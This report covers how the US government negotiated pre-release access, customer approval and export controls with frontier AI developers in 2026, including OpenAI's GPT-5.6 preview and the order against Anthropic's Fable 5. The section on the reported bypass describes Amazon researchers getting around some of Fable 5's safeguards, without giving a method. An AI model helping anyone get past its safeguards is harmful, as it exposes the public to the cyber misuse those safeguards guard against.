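# Informal arrangements between governments and frontier AI developers

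## What an informal arrangement is, and what counts as critical infrastructure

Governments now settle many questions by negotiating with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These questions include who sees a new model first, who may buy it, what an army may do with it and what public support the developer gets. An informal arrangement is an understanding on such a question that rests on negotiation, request or pressure rather than on a general, published and enforceable rule.

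OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, entered into an informal arrangement with the US government in June 2026. On the 26th it announced its GPT‑5.6 models but withheld them from most customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. "At their request", it would start with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It expected a general release within weeks and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

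### Five tests

Five questions separate an arrangement like this from a rule:

1. Publication: can outsiders read the text?
2. Enforcement: can either side compel the other, or penalise a breach?
3. Review: can a court examine it?
4. Generality: do the same terms apply to every firm in the same position?
5. Exchange: what does each side give?

The public has OpenAI's description of the request, which does not name the partners. OpenAI mentioned no penalty for refusing, but two weeks earlier the government had ordered Anthropic, a rival developer, to cut off foreign nationals from its best models. According to a Bloomberg account relayed in Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6*, OpenAI employees worried that the action against Anthropic might affect their own launches. Altman reportedly told them that the company had to work with officials' input even where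 it disagreed.

In practice, courts rarely review informal arrangements. American courts generally review agencies' final decisions, and when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for anyone to challenge. Courts have put some limits on official pressure, but they can act only after someone sues.

The terms were also specific to this case. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month under which developers could offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. That scheme was voluntary and still unfinished, and Mint reported that companies did not know whom to brief, what to disclose or how early. OpenAI accepted a delay and told the government who its first customers were. In return it got what it called the strongest path to broader availability, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for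 later releases.

The five questions deliberately leave out whether the company was willing. In *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil-society groups, puts very different things under one heading. They include the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained and the British government's agreement to test models before launch, but also "jawboning", in which officials threaten regulation or the loss of benefits. In each case an outsider sees a company agreeing to something, but the company's reasons are much harder to establish than the terms.

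### Where the borders run

Regulation applies to everyone in a class, through a published text with penalties behind it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, resembles regulation in that its text is public and lists internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. It is still an informal arrangement, because the companies signed voluntarily, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and it does not bind companies that did not sign. It may become more like regulation over time. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter, warned in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for firms that did not sign.

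In ordinary procurement, a government pays for a product under a contract that both sides can enforce. An "all lawful uses" clause can be a normal term in such a contract. It lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policy forbids. The demand for this clause goes beyond ordinary procurement when officials back it with a threat that reaches outside the contract, such as excluding the supplier from other government work. Such a threat was at issue in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude.

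Nationalisation moves ownership of a company to the state. A special share, or golden share, leaves the company in private hands but lets the government veto specified decisions. The United States took one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share is enforceable, so it is not entirely informal, but the government negotiates it with one company, and other firms in the industry do not face the same terms.

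Lobbying is a request that officials have no obligation to grant. OpenAI's work with the administration on a release process is harder to classify, because the company was advising on future rules while complying with a current request. If it received a role in drafting the rules in return for complying, both were part of one bargain. OpenAI mentioned the two in the same sentence, which suggests such an exchange but does not establish it.

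Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An informal arrangement does not necessarily lead to capture, and in June the company gave way. A standing private forum is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes coordinating bodies in which federal agencies and infrastructure owners held confidential discussions about threats. Outsiders cannot tell whether a closed meeting was used to warn about hackers or to ask for a weaker rule.

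### Critical infrastructure in American law

Those bodies belong to the federal system for protecting critical infrastructure, and several groups want AI brought into it. Congress wrote the usual definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, and it is codified at 42 U.S.C. § 5195c(e). It covers physical and virtual systems and assets that are "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, or public health or safety, or on several of these at once. The definition applies to systems and assets, not companies, and depends on the effects of their failure, so being popular, profitable or technically advanced is not enough for a product to qualify.

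Congress put no list of sectors in that section. Under presidential directives the government recognises 16, which Security Magazine names:

- chemicals, critical manufacturing, and the defence industrial base;
- communications, information technology, and financial services;
- energy, dams, nuclear facilities, and water and wastewater;
- food and agriculture, healthcare and public health, and emergency services;
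- transportation, commercial facilities, and government facilities.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the system.

As of 20 August 2026, AI was not among the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors, and data centres were not a sector of their own, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. On 20 November, Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that industry groups were still pressing for AI to be designated critical infrastructure. A US government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), listed developers of "super intelligence" (the administration's official term for AI since September) separately from "our critical infrastructure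 providers". This wording is consistent with AI still not being designated, but does not prove it.

Some AI assets may already belong to an existing critical infrastructure sector. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee in April that data centres were components of the communications and information technology sectors, and asked for better federal support for their owners (Montgomery, 2026). He also recommended designation, according to MeriTalk's report on the hearing. Later proposals differ in scope. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the think tank American Security Project, proposes making AI data centres the 17th sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would also include models, their weights (the trained numbers that make a model work), chips and the companies themselves.

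A company may also be able to gain critical infrastructure status less publicly. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI, a coordination programme the department introduced in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. No second source confirms this. If he is right, one official could give an AI developer the status, and that process would rate poorly on both publication and generality.

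Designation as critical infrastructure brings a sector more help than duties. CyberScoop lists incident response, security software, tailored threat intelligence and access to federal monitoring systems, often free of charge. The sector also gets a lead agency and channels for exchanging information. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that, for AI companies, those channels would serve largely to increase surveillance of the companies' critics. Readers cannot check the interests of the sources who made this prediction.

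In 2022, Congress told CISA to require reports of serious cyber incidents. CISA's 2024 proposed rule would cover larger organisations across the sectors, but the department was still seeking comments in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some other legal consequences do not depend on the sector list. Judges decide case by case whether a computer crime disrupted critical infrastructure and deserves a heavier sentence. The Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders to protect the power grid under a separate definition. Section 5195c itself contains no power to license, control prices or delay a product, and no promise to rescue a failing company. Its stated policy is partnership between government and private firms.

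The federal government has also applied the label unevenly. The Congressional Research Service reports that a federal database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later priority list had only 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA and others told government auditors that it was of little use. One critic of new designations told ClearanceJobs (2026) that Washington keeps naming things critical without creating the means to protect them.

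CISA's leadership seems to be losing interest in the categories. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was shifting its focus from broad sectors to the particular systems adversaries would most want to hit, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reports him saying that relationships, not formal designations, should guide which agency takes the lead. If CISA works that way, a developer's relationships with officials may matter more than whether it is formally listed as critical infrastructure.

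### Three claims about AI and infrastructure

Arguments for designation often run together three claims that need different evidence.

AI runs inside critical infrastructure. Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that all the other sectors rely on the AI capability in data centres, and that an attack on a water system or a substation could take that capability down. "All" is probably an overstatement, but the dependence is real enough to justify asking a bank or hospital which model it uses and what it would do without it.

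Another claim is that AI threatens critical infrastructure. The December statement warned of criminals and foreign adversaries using AI, but denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat. Defensive use can also cause damage. Boguslaw cites reports that hasty patches for flaws found by AI caused outages in aviation and banking. Such evidence supports testing models and restricting who gets them, as happened with GPT‑5.6, but it is irrelevant to how badly the country would fare if a developer closed.

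Whether the developer is itself critical infrastructure is a separate question. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that because other sectors depend on a handful of providers, a weakness in one model can spread through everything built on it. But heavy use of AI amounts to dependence on one developer only if its customers cannot switch in time. For a grid operator, that depends on how long it would take to move to a rival's model and what would fail in the meantime. Even if customers cannot switch in time, the developer's assets may be critical when the company is not, since a new owner could keep a bankrupt developer's data centres running. A case for protecting or rescuing the company therefore has to show that the company itself is critical, which evidence of heavy AI use or dependence on one developer's models is not enough to establish.

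### The powers behind a request

Officials who ask for something often have the power to order something. Three such powers matter most in the United States.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, and lets the government finance extra production. It also lets the government collect information from industry. The Biden administration used this power in a 2023 executive order to demand reports on the training of very large AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

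Under export control law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the country. It can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a named export now needs a licence.

Procurement exclusion relies on the government's role as a customer. An agency can keep a supplier's products out of government systems and contracts by finding that the supplier poses a supply chain risk. The Pentagon moved to exclude Claude this way.

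These powers have limits, and using them can lead to litigation. A request is quicker and less likely to end in a court loss for the official.

### The soft nationalization thesis

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gain control over frontier developers in roughly this piecemeal way. They thought it unlikely that the state would absorb the leading laboratories in a new Manhattan Project, as some writers expected at the time. The companies and their owners were worth trillions of dollars, their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business, and American policymakers believed in private competition. The government could also control the uses that worried it without owning the firms.

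They called the process soft nationalization. As security concerns grew, the government would use one policy lever after another, and the line between regulation and nationalization would blur. They listed thirteen groups of levers, including limits on customers and deployment, security requirements, control over key staff and the purchase of shares. Full nationalization would remain a last resort.

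These obstacles might not hold if a government came to regard superintelligence as a decisive danger. It could then find the money and the legal authority, and the result might be indistinguishable from full nationalisation. Cheng and Katzke accepted that this was possible, but expected officials to spend several years trying lesser measures first.

The GPT‑5.6 episode fits their prediction fairly well, since the government influenced who received a model and owned none of the company, but one case cannot show that control will keep growing. Their thesis is also mainly about what the state takes from the firm. In an informal arrangement, the firm also receives something from the state, whether contracts, land, electricity, credit, access to officials or forbearance, meaning an authority's choice not to use a power it has.

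### Grades of evidence

Evidence about these dealings comes in four grades. The best is a published text, such as a statute, an order or a signed accord, although it proves what the parties promised and not what they did. The second is an official statement, for which a government can be held to account. The third is a company statement, which is more useful on what the company did than on what officials wanted, because the company has its own interests to defend. The weakest is an unnamed source, who may be well placed but whose motives readers cannot judge. A report that many outlets repeat still counts as one source.

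The GPT‑5.6 preview shows why the grade of an arrangement matters. OpenAI says it told the government which partners were participating. Press accounts of what Altman told employees go further. Mint, citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at about 20 and, citing The Information, reported that the administration was expected to approve customers case by case. The Next Web (2026) attributed a similar claim to Bloomberg. Approving customers would give the government a veto, while telling it who they are would be only a courtesy. Altman's public complaint about the government "picking the customers" suggests a veto, but it is a passing remark by an interested party, and OpenAI's formal statement is compatible with either reading.

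## Government access to models before release

Government "access" to an unreleased model can mean any of three things. The government may test the model to find out what harm it could do. It may use the model before other customers can, for example to look for weaknesses in its own computer systems. Or it may have a say in who else receives the model and when. Testing takes some of the developer's staff time and creates a risk of leaks, but giving the government a say over customers can lose the developer sales and control of its launch.

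American officials started by testing models in 2024, and by June 2026 they were involved in choosing AI developers' customers. No published document gave them the power to approve models.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements, which MeriTalk dates to August 2024. Their partner was the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from using national security as a pretext for regulation. The unit's core work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still tested whether models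 could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the new administration's priorities. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

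NIST summarised the agreements without publishing their text. The summary mentions "voluntary product improvements" but not any power to delay a release. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Congress had not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Officials began to want more than test results in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software. OpenAI released its own cyber model, GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, to vetted users in the same month.

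OpenAI vetted government applicants the same way as commercial ones, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Both companies were also working with government agencies to decide who would have access.

Around the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 or so organisations. According to press accounts, it objected partly on national security grounds, presumably because each new user is another place from which the model could leak or be misused. It also objected that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second objection has little to do with danger. It concerns the government's competition with other customers for a scarce product, and a developer that held back those customers for this reason would be giving the government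 preferential access.

Anthropic did not say at the time whether it would challenge the government's authority to limit the preview. On 2 June it said it had added another 150 organisations, more than twice the number in dispute (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, Associated Press). It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection, Anthropic had found more computing power, or the two sides had agreed on a list.

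Meanwhile, the administration was considering broader government review of AI models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups in late April. The office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An early draft order would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

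### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a revised text without a ceremony on 2 June. A draft had given the government 90 days with a model, and the final version cut this to 30.

The text is public, as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

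1. ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model";
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to select those trusted partners, the organisations that will have the model early.

After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The director bases this decision on a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. CAISI has no named role, although the agencies designing the framework had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. In October, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) called the institute "a bit player" in the current debates.

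The order covered all three kinds of access. It addressed testing and the choice of partners, and it directed the Department of Homeland Security to make cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for government agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

The order's 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners. A developer could give the government a model for 30 days, keep it in a restricted preview for another three months at officials' request, and still be within the order's terms.

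The order also leaves much of the developer's protection to the framework. Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure. But under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If a model leaked from a government computer, its developer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a separate contract.

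Section 3 of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing all new models, since that would chill free speech and innovation. However, section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used one of these powers, export control, to force Anthropic to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer can therefore refuse a review without breaching the order, but it has no assurance that officials won't use their other powers.

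Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the voluntary design but told O'Brien that the NSA director had too much discretion. He said officials could "weaponize" the policy against a company they were in conflict with, and gave Anthropic as the example.

Lawyers expected developers to come under some pressure to follow the voluntary process. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the review period and the trusted-partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If most developers allow for them, one that skips the review will stand out.

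### The GPT‑5.6 preview

OpenAI had GPT‑5.6 ready before the framework was finished. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models. The source also said that the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, both part of the White House, had asked for the limited release. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

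On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited preview, according to people who spoke to The Information. He also discussed the model that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it, in the words of Axios. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time, Quartz (2026) reported.

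The public announcement followed on the Friday. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, had not reached the "critical" cyber level in OpenAI's internal risk rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working one. OpenAI warned that such tests could not capture every way someone might combine the model with other tools. Besides the government's request, it cited this uncertainty as a reason for the phased release, and it gave the same reason for the stronger safeguards. It also wanted to learn during the preview whether the safeguards were blocking legitimate work.

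This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay the government caused. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview. It would have been less likely to involve officials in the customer list, since it said publicly that such a process kept its best tools from people who needed them.

CAISI carried out the evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would make the models generally available. By then the White House had cleared the launch after tests and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, Deutsche Welle, 2026). OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

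The memo, Lutnick's reported wish and the July clearance all suggest that officials did more than receive OpenAI's list of partners. All three became public through unnamed sources or a leaked document, and Altman had an incentive to attribute an unwelcome delay to the government. But the three pieces of evidence agree with one another and concern different stages of the release, so the arrangement probably amounted to approval in practice. There is no evidence of what officials would have done if OpenAI had added a customer they disliked or launched without clearance.

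The source who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was intervening more forcefully. The source said officials stepped in because GPT‑5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. That is a reasonable motive for testing the model, but it explains less well why officials would need to approve customers one by one, unless they also doubted OpenAI's ability to vet them.

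### How a test becomes an approval

A test gives officials information, but it also begins to work as an approval once the developer waits for the result before launching. OpenAI had several reasons to wait in June, none of which depended on anyone making a threat. Officials with unanswered questions could have turned to export controls, as they had just done with Anthropic. If OpenAI had launched anyway and criminals had misused the model, it would have had to explain why it had ignored the government's concerns. It would also soon be bringing its next model to the same officials.

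The lack of a published standard adds to the pressure on developers. A licence applicant can usually argue that it has met the criteria, but a developer in a voluntary review has no published criteria to cite, so the review ends when officials are satisfied. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Early access does not always go this far. In July, Google said that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the launch (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There was no report that officials had restricted the model's customers. A government veto seems more likely when a model is near the frontier of cyber capability and its developer has recently seen a rival lose a product. OpenAI also had some reason to favor the informal process.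 It got its general release within two weeks, and a statutory licensing system might have taken longer.

### The August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the framework. Two days later, a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation, but neither article gave details of the framework's contents.

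On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini. She described the document as a draft and was unsure whether it was final, despite the official's statement the day before.

Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed people whom officials had briefed, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed-source models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although officials told companies that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

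During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Employee access would be limited, though Axios did not specify whether this meant government or developer employees. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge, which could make it harder for a developer to find out who must be satisfied before a review ends.

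Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing at that stage is better because the government examines roughly what customers will get. But any objection is more disruptive, because the developer has often already set a launch date and reserved computing power for customers.

The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold for covered models is classified too. Officials would share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company that does not know the threshold has to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered, and asking is the first step in the voluntary process.

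The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. None of these accounts names a model that has gone through the framework, so it is unclear whether officials have applied it. It is also unclear who the trusted partners will be and whether they could include foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

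### The argument over secrecy

Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling". He wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the most important technology in the world. No one can be penalised for ignoring a voluntary rule, so it depends heavily on public pressure, and the public cannot press companies to follow a rule it has not read.

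Groups that disagree about regulation made similar complaints about the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The first group fears that the framework requires too little of developers and the second that it requires too much, but neither can check.

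Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. For now, the exemption for open models reduces the harm to those developers. A smaller closed-source company whose next model might cross the threshold is at a greater disadvantage, because its larger rivals already know what the review involves. Semafor reported that some in the industry feared such companies would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Officials nevertheless told the invited firms that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

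The administration has said little in reply. An official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified, but this does not explain why it is withholding the framework. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for a reason.

Security is a better argument for secrecy. According to Reuters, American officials want early access so they can identify threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before a model spreads. Publishing the benchmark could reveal to an adversary which capabilities the NSA can measure, and a developer could adjust a model to score just below the threshold. This is a good reason to classify the tests, but it hardly applies to the rest of the framework, such as who makes the decisions, how a company can dispute one, how officials choose trusted partners and what happens to a model after 30 days. An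 attacker would gain little from knowing any of that, and the order does not require the government to keep it secret.

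## The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and 18 days later the department withdrew the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order was formal and carried criminal penalties, but the two sides ended it by negotiation.

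### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had told the government several times about the release of Fable 5, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the model came out, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which cites the Washington Post.

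On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government phoned to say that the company had 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. In Axios's chronology, the 90-minute deadline was part of a request made before the letter, and the order followed because that request had failed. Some later accounts instead say the 90 minutes was the time allowed to comply with the letter.

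The letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls usually work through a public list. The Commerce Department assigns a type of product to a category, and any company that wants to send it to certain destinations needs a licence. An is-informed letter instead imposes a licence requirement on one company, confidentially and immediately, without public consultation.

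The department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

The letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which described a copy that Bloomberg saw. The requirement covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement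 would last until the department revised or rescinded it in a later letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
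- 15 CFR § 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models served, and the order treated a Canadian the same way as a Russian. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds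 to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

The first ground also raises a procedural question. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process in § 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked about the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June, but no public reply is known.

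### Treating remote use as an export

Fable 5 users send prompts over the internet and get answers back, while the model's weights stay on the servers that run it. To apply export law to this exchange, the Commerce Department had to treat access to the model as an export of the model.

The Commerce Department had taken a different view for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security found that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them widely, according to Mayer Brown. The Biden administration had written a rule that put model weights under export control but did not cover the use of a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

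Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology from abroad. The House passed it in January 2026. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence of that than the department's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law.

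Some arguments favor the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, as the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless pointed out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, and they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, which a frontier model has. Access to a model may also give away some of its technology over time, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejected this second argument by comparing model access with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a customer runs, but the regulations still exclude compiled programs from the rule on deemed exports.

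A more promising theory is that some of the model's answers about cyberattacks might count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this argument three days after the order, before its text was public, and concluded that the government had a plausible legal framework (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein, 2026). But the letter, once published, restricted the models themselves and not particular answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

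The department's case was probably strongest when applied to foreign employees with access to the weights, since both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review regarded the weights as technology in the ordinary sense. It was much weaker when applied to customers, who were nearly all of the people the shutdown affected.

### The reported bypass

Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according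 to Axios, which did not name the companies.

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplied it with computing power. Herrera and Nolan put Amazon's investment at $13 billion or more, while Fortune (2026) had reported about $8 billion two days earlier, with up to $25 billion more committed. Fortune also attributed more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Amazon therefore had a lot to lose from a shutdown. This counts against the idea that it invented the problem, but nobody has shown that Jassy expected a shutdown.

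David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He also claimed that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

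Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

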